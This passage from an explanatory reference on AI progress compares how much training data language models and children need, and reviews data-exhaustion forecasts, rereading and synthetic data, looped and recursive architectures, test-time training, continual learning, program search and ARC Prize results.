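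The tests in rare programming languages come closer to a controlled comparison, because the problems stayed the same. GPT-5.4 solved almost none of them at first, but almost all once it could run and edit its programs. The coding harness added tools as well as feedback, but the improvement suggests that a strong model can handle a very unfamiliar task if it can find out where it went wrong.

So the strongest models no longer seem to fail on new problems as a rule, but they are still unreliable where errors are hard to detect, including on fairly ordinary work. The cause could be a weakness in how the models learn, if a better method would carry skill from mathematics and games over to tasks without a checker. It could also be a gap in training that developers will fill one field at a time as they find ways to grade the work. The Remote Labor Index fits both explanations, since Fable 5.2's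 higher score could come from better transfer or from more training on similar projects.

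## How much more data than a person does a model need, and is data running out?

If developers have to fill the gaps in a model's training one field at a time, progress depends on how many examples each field requires and whether that many exist. Language models train on far more text than any person hears or reads, and the amount of public text is growing much more slowly than the computing power available to process it.

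### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that people say at most roughly a million words a month around a child, and nearer 100,000 in homes with little conversation. Recordings give similar numbers. *Growing Up in a Digital World* found that adults spoke an average of 17,267 words a day around 84 two-year-olds, or about 6.3 million a year, with a range from 1.5 million to 12.6 million. Reading adds more later, and Frank estimates that a keen reader may have met 400 million words by the age of 20.

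DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at the 1.3 tokens per word that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes. The table compares this with Frank's estimates for ages 5 and 20, and with *Reading Without a Reader*'s figure of 100 million words by age 13.

| Person | Words heard or read | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
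| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4,200,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 420,000 |
| Typical 13-year-old | 100 million | 250,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 63,000 |

Frank estimated in 2023 that models such as GPT-3 were trained on three to five orders of magnitude more data than a person receives. DeepSeek later used 66 times as many tokens as GPT-3's developers did, so the gap has grown.

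These ratios show how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs for any one skill. V4-Pro also had to learn programming and facts from more fields than anyone could study in a lifetime. A fairer test is to give a model about as much text as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) traces these sizes to an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text.

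Since 2025 the rules have also limited most entries to about ten passes over the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the limit: children don't hear everything dozens or hundreds of times, and unlimited passes favoured teams with more computing power.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people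 score roughly 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

For everyday grammar, a model may need much less text than the ratios above suggest. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Pythia-410m, an ordinary small language model, scored 80.5% after about 300 billion tokens. GPT-BERT did as well with about 23,000 times fewer words, although it read them several times. Pythia probably learned much of its grammar long before its training ended, so the comparison exaggerates GPT-BERT's advantage. Still, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round beat Llama 2, a much larger Meta model, on the challenge's own tests.

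But other skills take more data to learn. To turn "the boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier in the sentence. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words do little better than chance at forming questions. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and mastered most grammar.

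*Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the amount of text grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

The small models also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of their tests with such prompts, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for the ability to emerge. They cite evidence that the attention patterns behind this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is five to ten times as much text as Frank's keen reader has encountered by the age of 20.

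Some BabyLM entries had help that no child gets. GPT-BERT's winning entry in 2024 trained on about as much text as a child gets, but the selection was much more informative. Only about 10% of it was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model.

Changes of method do help at this scale. Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries in 2025 changed the architecture or the training objective. Ordering the training text by difficulty was more popular but less effective. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that on small datasets, larger standard transformers fitted the training text better but often did worse on tests. With 10 million words of training text, applying the same layers repeatedly raised the average score on three tests slightly, from 45.1% to 46.2%.

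### Why do children need less?

Frank offers three explanations, which could all be true. Children see, hear and touch what people are talking about. Much of the speech they hear is part of a conversation with them. Evolution also shaped their brains before they heard any language.

BabyLM has tried rough versions of the first two by letting entrants train models on pictures with captions, or have a larger model correct the small one's writing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baseline models, and no entry with a teacher model beat the best models trained on text alone. That may only show that current methods make poor use of pictures and feedback. But sight can't be essential for learning a language, since children blind from birth also learn to speak.

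A brain that evolution has prepared for learning is, in this reference's terms, a better algorithm, perhaps with some knowledge built in. So if evolution explains why children learn efficiently, that supports the view that machine learning lacks good algorithms, though people often cite evolution to argue that the comparison is unfair to models. Sutskever added, in his conversation with Patel, that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can hardly have prepared them for those in particular.

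Children may also become better learners as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ,

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. With κ = 1, every hour of listening adds equally to the odds. His estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 10.6, a child who gets 10% older becomes 2.7 times as likely, in terms of odds, to say the word. With κ = 1, the odds would rise by only 10%.

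Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed close to 1, so they seemed to get no better at learning from further text. The contrast with children is suggestive, but children's memory and control of speech also improve with age, and Frank's method can't separate these from skill at learning. The measures also differ, because parents reported which words their children said, while the models were scored on how well they predicted each word.

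Large models can learn a new task quickly from the text in their context, as GPT-6 Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games, and figures for training data don't include this learning. One could therefore treat pretraining as the counterpart of evolution and childhood together, and compare people and models only on what they learn afterwards. By that measure, the strongest models can be as efficient as people at some tasks. But they became this efficient only after training on vast amounts of data, and for other tasks developers still have to supply many examples.

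### When does public text run out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and how fast training sets are growing. They first predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train each model on more text than makes the best use of compute. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, put the stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

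DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of a stock of 300 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. If developers split extra compute evenly between bigger models and more text, training sets double each year. A developer now at 33 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years, around the start of 2030. It would take less than two years if the stock were 100 trillion, and about five if it were 1,000 trillion.

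Using up public text would not end progress. The estimate leaves out private messages and other unpublished writing. Villalobos and colleagues also expected synthetic data, better data efficiency and transfer from fields with more data to help. Developers can also train on the same text again.

### How much is a second reading worth?

Training a model on the same text repeatedly helps up to a point. After that the model overfits, meaning it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. The gains then faded rapidly, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts. If training sets double each year, four passes put off the shortage by two years.

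Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in this case 200 million tokens from the web. With the usual training recipe, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the model worse.

They then used much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With this change, performance kept improving as models got bigger. They also trained several models on the same text, starting from different random weights, and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one model's predictions.

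With strong weight decay, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times the text. Averaging five such models raised this to 3.75 times. From fitted curves, Kim and colleagues estimated that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach 5.17 times. These figures exclude the gain from ordinary rereading, because the standard recipe already used the best number of passes over the text.

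Several teams have built on this work. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each text once in its normal form and once with random words hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of the model after every two passes over the data and trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before. They then averaged the copies, giving more weight to the more useful ones. With 960 passes over 100 million tokens, the result matched a standard recipe that had about 12.9 times as much text.

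| Method | Unique text | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3× |
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.09× |
| Five models averaged (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75× |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (Kim and colleagues, extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17× |
| Many linked copies averaged (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 12.9× |
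| Eight models averaged, extra maths training (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion | 17.5× |

The rows have different baselines, so we can't multiply their figures together or use them to rank the methods. For example, Mandal and colleagues' strong baseline, which averages eight separate models, already reaches about 10×, so their new techniques account only for the increase from 10× to 12.9×. Kim and colleagues got the 17.5× in the last row by training an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight averaged models that reread 4 billion tokens slightly outscored one model trained on the full 73 billion, but the single model used an earlier team's settings, which were worse than those Kim and colleagues had found. On the smaller dataset, better settings and rereading alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and averaging eight models added less than that.

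A weak baseline can also make a new kind of model look better than it is. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words, and earlier studies found that they did better than ordinary transformers when data was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the transformer. But the diffusion model lost its advantage when both were trained with strong weight decay, which brought its loss to 3.48 and the transformer's to 3.42.

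All these experiments are tiny compared with a commercial training run. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the gain stays about the same with more text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times the largest amount they tested.

Rereading may also take too long. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. With a conventional batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates), the model stopped improving after 8 passes. A smaller batch raised that to 20, and further changes, such as joining the documents together differently on each pass, raised it to 32. But smaller batches mean more updates, which have to happen one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need over 20 years to get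 nearly the full benefit of rereading. Developers can shorten this by using more chips to speed up each update, or by using larger batches, which give up some of the gain.

### Can models write their own training data?

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. To test the simplest version, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on real text alone, even though the generated text contained no new facts about the world.

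Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a model trained in this way in effect averages itself with its teacher. If so, the generated text helps the model learn more from the original text but doesn't really add to the supply of data. Other researchers have found, however, that training on model-written text can make models steadily worse. Kim and colleagues credit the real text in their mixture with preventing this.

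Text from a stronger model can help a weaker one much more. Very small models trained on children's stories written by a large model have learned to write surprisingly well, and the results in *Baby Scale* also favour synthetic text for teaching meaning and world knowledge. But the large model first had to learn from human writing. Copying its knowledge makes smaller models cheaper to train but doesn't help the largest much.

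A model can learn something new from its own attempts when an outside test can reject its mistakes, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The supply of these examples is limited by compute and the need for such a test, rather than by the amount of human writing.

So synthetic data will probably extend the supply of training data very unevenly. It is unclear how much web text a billion tokens of checked mathematics could replace, and for a skill like judging what a client wants, they might replace almost none.

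### What scarcity would mean for algorithms

The usual scaling law for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

More compute allows a larger N, but once the text has run out, the last term stops shrinking. An algorithm that learns k times as much from each token has the same effect as replacing D with kD. In Kim and colleagues' fits, β is about 0.235, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency cuts the last term by about a third. Halving it with more text alone would take about 19 times as much, and the web would need about a century to grow that much at 3% a year. A developer with growing compute but little new text would therefore have good reason to look for better algorithms. Many improvements may remain to be found, since the gains so far are very small compared with the gap between models and people.

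The argument is weaker if compute can substitute for data. Weight decay and averaging are old techniques that became worth using so heavily largely because of spare compute. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training compute and scores, even though every entrant had the same limit on text. Scarce data can therefore make both compute and new algorithms more valuable, at least until more passes over the data and larger averages stop helping.

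Developers may also avoid the shortage by buying private text, filtering what they have more carefully or generating examples that a program can check. Models improved very quickly in 2026, the first year in which Villalobos and colleagues thought public text might run out. A shortage of text has therefore not yet stopped progress, but we can't tell whether the supply is still ample because the leading companies rarely disclose what they train on.

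Efficient learning may matter most for work that the web covers badly. There aren't several trillion tokens showing how professionals deal with unclear instructions, and each new example may take one expert hours to produce and require another to judge it. A model that could learn such work from a hundred examples instead of a million would be valuable even if public text never ran out.

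## Do other architectures or ways of training generalise better?

To help models learn more from fewer examples, researchers have changed the network's architecture, kept updating its weights after training, or combined it with a search over programs. Some of these methods fix failures that ordinary transformers show in controlled tests. But the best results on new problems come mostly from systems built on large pretrained transformers, so it is hard to tell how much these methods contribute.

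### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer stores facts in particular layers, which makes it hard to use one fact to look up another. Given the query "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", early layers can retrieve John Lennon, and later layers then have to retrieve Yoko Ono. The later layers can't do this if the network has stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in its early layers.

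A looped or recurrent-depth transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so every fact is available at every step. If f stands for a block of L layers and h⁽⁰⁾ for the vectors of the input tokens, the network computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

A looped transformer applies the same L layers R times, then reads its answer from the last result. It is as deep as a network with L × R layers but has only as many parameters as one with L. For the query above, the input could be three tokens: *Imagine*, "performer" and "spouse". In the first loop, attention brings *Imagine* to the "performer" position, where the layers retrieve Lennon. In the second, attention brings Lennon to the "spouse" position, where the same layers retrieve Ono.

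*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared looped networks with ordinary transformers on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The networks trained on every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step training question. Each test question combined two facts from that 5%. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely, and so did an eight-layer one, which matched the depth and compute of a four-layer block looped twice. The looped network learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 epochs (passes over the training set), or 2,000 with four loops.

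The ordinary network often found the middle entity, the counterpart of Lennon, but failed at the next step. Training had never required it to use the facts needed for that step in its later layers, so it had not learned to store them there.

Loops also helped with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained a network with eight loops on chains of up to 16 facts. It could answer questions with up to 24 facts if it looped more times during the test, but with only eight loops it did poorly beyond 16. Among networks trained on chains of up to 12 facts, the one trained with six loops reached 14 facts and the one trained with eight reached 19.

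More loops eventually make the answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. The gap between the network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one peaks and then shrinks, and the peak is lower for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues reduced the problem by stopping the loop when the network's predictions had nearly ceased to change and it was confident in one of them. When they checked only whether the predictions had settled, the loop often stopped too early.

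The main drawback of looping is computing time, because each loop takes as much computation as another pass through the block. Training can also be slow: one network took over 1.3 million updates to learn chains of four facts, although it then learned each longer chain in fewer than 8,000. Looping also leaves fewer parameters for storing facts. In a larger test that Kohli and colleagues cite, looped models trained on 250 billion tokens were better at reasoning than ordinary models of the same depth, but worse at memorising and at predicting text.

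These experiments show a real advantage for a different architecture trained on the same data, but they tested only answers given without written steps. A model that writes "John Lennon" before it looks up his wife's name feeds "John Lennon" back into its first layer, which gives it much of the same benefit. Loops may do this with less compute, or help when the intermediate result is hard to put into words, but their advantage over a reasoning model is probably much smaller than over a model that must answer at once.

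### Tiny recursive networks

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in 2025 by the company Sapient Intelligence, has only 27 million parameters. One part of it updates quickly and another slowly, and an outer loop feeds its answer back in so the model can improve it. Its developers reported about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of coloured-grid puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured 32% on hidden puzzles, both strikingly high scores for a network with no language pretraining.

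The Foundation then removed or replaced parts of the model to find out which mattered. Its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that the two-speed design helped only a little. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well in its place. The outer loop mattered much more, and so did training on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle.

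Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the outer loop and drops the hierarchy. The network holds the question x, a current answer y and working notes z, all as vectors. It updates z several times from x, y and z, then updates y from y and z. It can repeat this up to 16 times, so it has several chances to correct a mistake. ARC Prize (2025) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters.

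In March 2026, however, Mithil Vakde matched this score with a small ordinary transformer that has no recursion (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. CompressARC, another small system from 2025, has 76,000 parameters and trains a new network on each puzzle.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
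| Vakde's transformer, trained on all puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
| Vakde's transformer, trained on each puzzle separately | 20% | – |
| CompressARC, trained on each puzzle separately | 20% | 4% |

Vakde also measured which parts of his model mattered. It has a learned vector for each puzzle, and a positional encoding that marks each cell's place in three dimensions. Removing the vectors cut the score from 44% to 24%, and so did replacing the encoding with a one-dimensional one. He concludes that most of the performance came from representing the puzzles well, and that the Foundation was too quick to credit recursion for the earlier results. He also objects to calling the Tiny Recursive Model a 7-million-parameter network, because that figure leaves out over 100 million trained embedding weights.

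His result shows that a network can reach this score without recursion, but a recursive network with his encoding might do better still. Kohli and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence on whether recursion helps because they changed only the loops, though their task was much more artificial. Scores for all these small systems fall by at least four-fifths on ARC-AGI-2, so none of them had found a general way to solve grid puzzles.

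### Test-time training

A standard model's weights stay fixed once it is in use, but test-time training updates them for each new task. The system turns the task's few worked examples into a small training set, trains on it briefly, answers, and then discards the changes.

NVARC, which won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, works this way. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes its released version, a language model with 4 billion parameters and a vocabulary cut to 16 tokens, mostly colours. For each puzzle, the system makes 128 variants of the examples by rotating and reflecting the grids, swapping colours and changing the order. Most puzzle rules survive these changes, so the model can learn from the variants what to ignore.

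It then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of B is 256 wide, that means about 2 million adjustable numbers instead of 17 million. After training, the system searches for likely answer grids in 16 versions of the test input. It submits the two that come up most often and still look probable when it views them in other orientations.

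Training took between 193 and 870 seconds per puzzle, and the whole procedure took between 517 and 1,371 seconds. The competition allows 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards for 240 puzzles, an average of 720 seconds per puzzle on one card.

Nguyen and Trinh compare results with and without the extra training on two small sets of puzzles. The extra training raised the number solved from 2 to 6 out of 30 artificial puzzles, and from 2 to 3 out of 18 inputs from real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. These samples are too small to measure the benefit precisely. The full system averaged 29.0% on the semi-private puzzles. More training beforehand on 1,920 real puzzle records and better scheduling raised this to 33.1%.

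Nguyen and Trinh found that artificial training puzzles didn't help. They generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, and checked that each rule behaved differently from the others and that simple shortcuts failed. The model learned to fit these puzzles, but no version trained on them did better on real puzzles than the one trained on real puzzles alone. The artificial puzzles differed from the real ones in consistent ways. For example, the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of them, compared with 70% of the real public test puzzles. A large supply of varied data may therefore do little if it varies in different ways from the real data.

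### Continual learning and forgetting

After each task, test-time training discards what the model has learned. A continual learner would keep it, as a person does when learning a new job. The main difficulty is forgetting, because many skills share the same weights and an update for one can damage another.

Suppose a step of size η changes the weights θ to reduce the loss on a new task, whose gradient is g_new. The loss on an old task with gradient g_old becomes approximately

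L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step helps both tasks, but if they point in opposing directions, the step raises the loss on the old task. Ordinary training doesn't detect this increase unless it also includes examples of the old task.

The simplest protection is to keep training on old material. Kohli and colleagues trained their looped networks on progressively longer chains while keeping all the shorter ones in the mixture. But when they continued training on 21-fact chains alone, one network reached 90% accuracy on them in as few as 50 updates, far fewer than with the mixture. Covering everything also takes more training as the number of skills grows, and a company may not be allowed to keep its customers' data.

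Other methods try to limit how much a model forgets when it learns something new. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested whether it could still answer general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% when they updated just the memory slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. In the same year, researchers at MIT trained a model to write its own study material and choose how to train on it. This helped it absorb new information, but it did worse on earlier material as the updates accumulated.

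*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares weight updates with the main alternative, leaving the weights fixed and letting the model keep notes. The learner attempts 200 instances of 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle returns after a gap with a new input, so remembering the earlier answer doesn't help. The learner loses one point for each worked example or wrong answer, and all 16 points if it fails an instance. At the end, the researchers freeze the learner and test it on new instances of the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it hasn't seen.

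They measure how much the learner saves compared with the same learner when its memory is wiped before every instance:

saving = (U₀ − U)/U₀,

where U₀ is the average cost without memory and U the cost with it. If memory reduces the average cost from 8 points to 6, the saving is 0.25.

| Model | What it keeps | Saving on puzzles it has met | Saving on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Worked examples | 0.37 | −0.01 |
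| Qwen3.5-9B | A tested program for each puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Updated weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes, with expert advice on what to save | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Notes and programs helped when a puzzle came back, but only the weight updates clearly helped with new puzzles. The 0.07 for GLM's guided notes is within the margin of error. The benefit for new puzzles grew when the model learned from two or four users at once, which gave it more varied material.

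But Qwen learned this by imitating GLM, a stronger model that could also read expert advice, rather than from its own experience. Its gain on new puzzles may therefore largely come from GLM's general skill at such puzzles. GLM's notes did not pass on that skill, which is a point in favour of changing the weights. Lenton and colleagues also tried training methods without such a teacher, but these didn't succeed, so the study doesn't show that a deployed model can acquire the skill by itself.

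### Could notes and long contexts be enough?

People who think continual learning is unnecessary can point to GPT-6 Astra, which learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without changing its weights. According to ARC Prize, software that kept Astra's reasoning from move to move cut its token use by 49% on the games it solved both with and without the software. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 competition's best-paper prize with a system that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

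Vakde doubts that software built around a model will ever solve continual learning. Lenton and colleagues' results give this view some support, because most of their note-taking systems saved less than a plain cache of worked examples, even on puzzles they had already been given. But their models are far weaker than Astra, and the stronger of the two models they compared wrote the best notes, so a frontier model may be better at choosing what to write down.

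The two sides also rely on different tests. One uses games, which last a few hundred moves and have rules that fit easily into a page of notes, while the other points to jobs, which can last for years and teach people things they often can't put into words. Astra's result shows that context can replace weight updates within a single, well-defined task, but nobody has shown that it does so for a skill that takes months to acquire. Until someone tests this with frontier models, we won't know whether they need continual learning.

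### Searching for programs

Program search looks for a short program that turns each example input into its output, then runs the program on the test input. Programs that fail on an example are easy to reject, and a correct program works on grids of any size. But a program can fit every example and still produce the wrong output for the test input.

The number of possible programs is a bigger problem. In Nguyen and Trinh's simplest puzzle language, a program selects an object, transforms its shape and draws the result. There are 50 ways to select, 48 to transform, 27 to draw and 2 definitions of an object, which gives 129,600 programs. When they allowed one or two more operations, the total rose to 88.4 million. A useful search therefore needs good guesses about which programs to try.

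Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system called AlexNot that has no neural network at all. It improves programs by evolutionary search, using hand-written pattern detectors to suggest promising ones. It prefers programs that compress the examples well. In its usual form, this principle means choosing the program p that minimises

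length(p) + length(D | p),

where D is the examples and the second term is the information needed to correct p's mistakes. A program that memorises every output makes no mistakes but is very long, while a trivial program is short but leaves almost everything to correct.

AlexNot scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, about 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025. Its score was slightly above the 12.6% that came third in that year's competition, although the competition used hidden puzzles. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better in combination. The gain is modest, however, as Nguyen and Trinh measured about 29% for NVARC alone and found that repeated runs of such systems typically differ by about two points.

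The system learns from very few examples partly because its designers built in detectors for the patterns to look for. That is a sensible way to solve grid puzzles, but people would have to supply new detectors for most other kinds of work. Case and Danger have adapted the method to find differential equations in noisy data. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

A language model can supply the guesses instead. ARC Prize describes systems in which a model writes candidate programs, runs them on the examples and revises the most promising. One of these, SOAR, also trains the model on its own past searches, and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. The company Poetiq added a revision loop to Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

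### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize competition is useful for comparing methods because every entry must run offline on the same hardware. In 2025 the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.0%. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. The computing limit during the test was the same, so the gain must have come from what the entrants loaded onto the machines. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (Faisal and EconoTimes, 2026) reports Chen's score but not his method, so his result doesn't favour any of the approaches above.

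One strong entry, Simon Frieder's "No Silver Bullets" system, uses several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on ARC-AGI-2. The copies write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another process inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each copy makes a few moves to test an idea about the game's rules. It then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can consult later.

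Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so everything the system learned about a game went into its context and files. The system scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Some of its ability may still come from special training, because one of the final entries for each track used weights that Frieder had trained earlier by reinforcement learning. Much of the remaining work was ordinary engineering, such as removing less useful experts and storing the others at three bits per number so that the model would fit in memory.

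Nguyen and Trinh used the same language model, also compressed to fit the hardware, and scored 56.7%. The 30-point difference must therefore come from how the two teams compressed, trained and used the model. Nguyen and Trinh's language model also did much better than their test-time-trained grid model, which averaged 33.1%, even though they didn't train the language model on individual puzzles.

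### New learning algorithms or better models and software?

Most entries differ in several ways at once, but a few comparisons hold either the model or the software fixed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent software | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 50.2% | 85.1% |
| Poetiq's revision loop added | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |
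| Fine-tuning and a better answering procedure | Qwen3.8-27B | ARC-AGI-2, 12-hour limit | 26.8% | 44.0% |

The top row comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which describes a single agent with 50 lines of instructions. This agent replaced an earlier system of six specialised agents with more than 6,000 lines of prompts and supporting code. Changing the model then raised the score by 35 points and reduced the cost per game. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, reported something similar about its entry in June. ARC Prize says the team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see images, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse.

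Gains from software can be easy to misread. Most of the improvement in the bottom row came from the answering procedure, but the Foundation had measured 42.4% for the unmodified model with no time limit, so the procedure mainly recovered performance lost to the 12-hour limit. Poetiq's gain came instead from spending far more on each puzzle.

So the jump from 24% to over 85% seems to come more from stronger pretrained transformers and better ways of using them than from any new architecture. This fits what ARC Prize wrote in December 2025, that engineering had become the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while solving them efficiently still needed new ideas. Looped networks have the best controlled evidence of better generalisation, but no entry described here used them to get a leading score.

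Learning algorithms also played a part, since the stronger transformers are partly the product of new training methods. Vakde observes that models without reasoning training kept scoring below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 while reasoning models improved steadily. If he is right, much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which counts as an algorithm in this reference, though he suspects that large amounts of artificial puzzle data were just as important.

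There are also signs of progress without large-scale pretraining. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. The year before, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8%, and NVARC, the system that won the 2025 competition, scored 24% using a pretrained model many times larger than Faisal's. Since Faisal's model had no large-scale pretraining, better methods or better puzzle data must account for most of its score. The score is still well below what pretrained models achieve on the same hardware.

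## How much past progress came from algorithms, from data and from compute?

Much of the recent progress on grid puzzles came from stronger pretrained models, whose developers had changed their methods, data and compute together. To divide the credit for such progress, most researchers use compute as a common unit and ask how much more of it an old method would have needed to match a new one.

### Progress as saved compute

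If an old training method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, f(C), so the new method needs C/f(C) FLOPs to match what the old method achieves with C. The gain can therefore differ between small and large training runs, which most earlier estimates did not allow.

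Two scaling laws show when it will differ. Let the old and new methods have the same irreducible loss E and follow

L_old = E + aC^(−α) and L_new = E + bC^(−β).

If the new method matches the old one with compute C′, their reducible losses are equal, so b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α). Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

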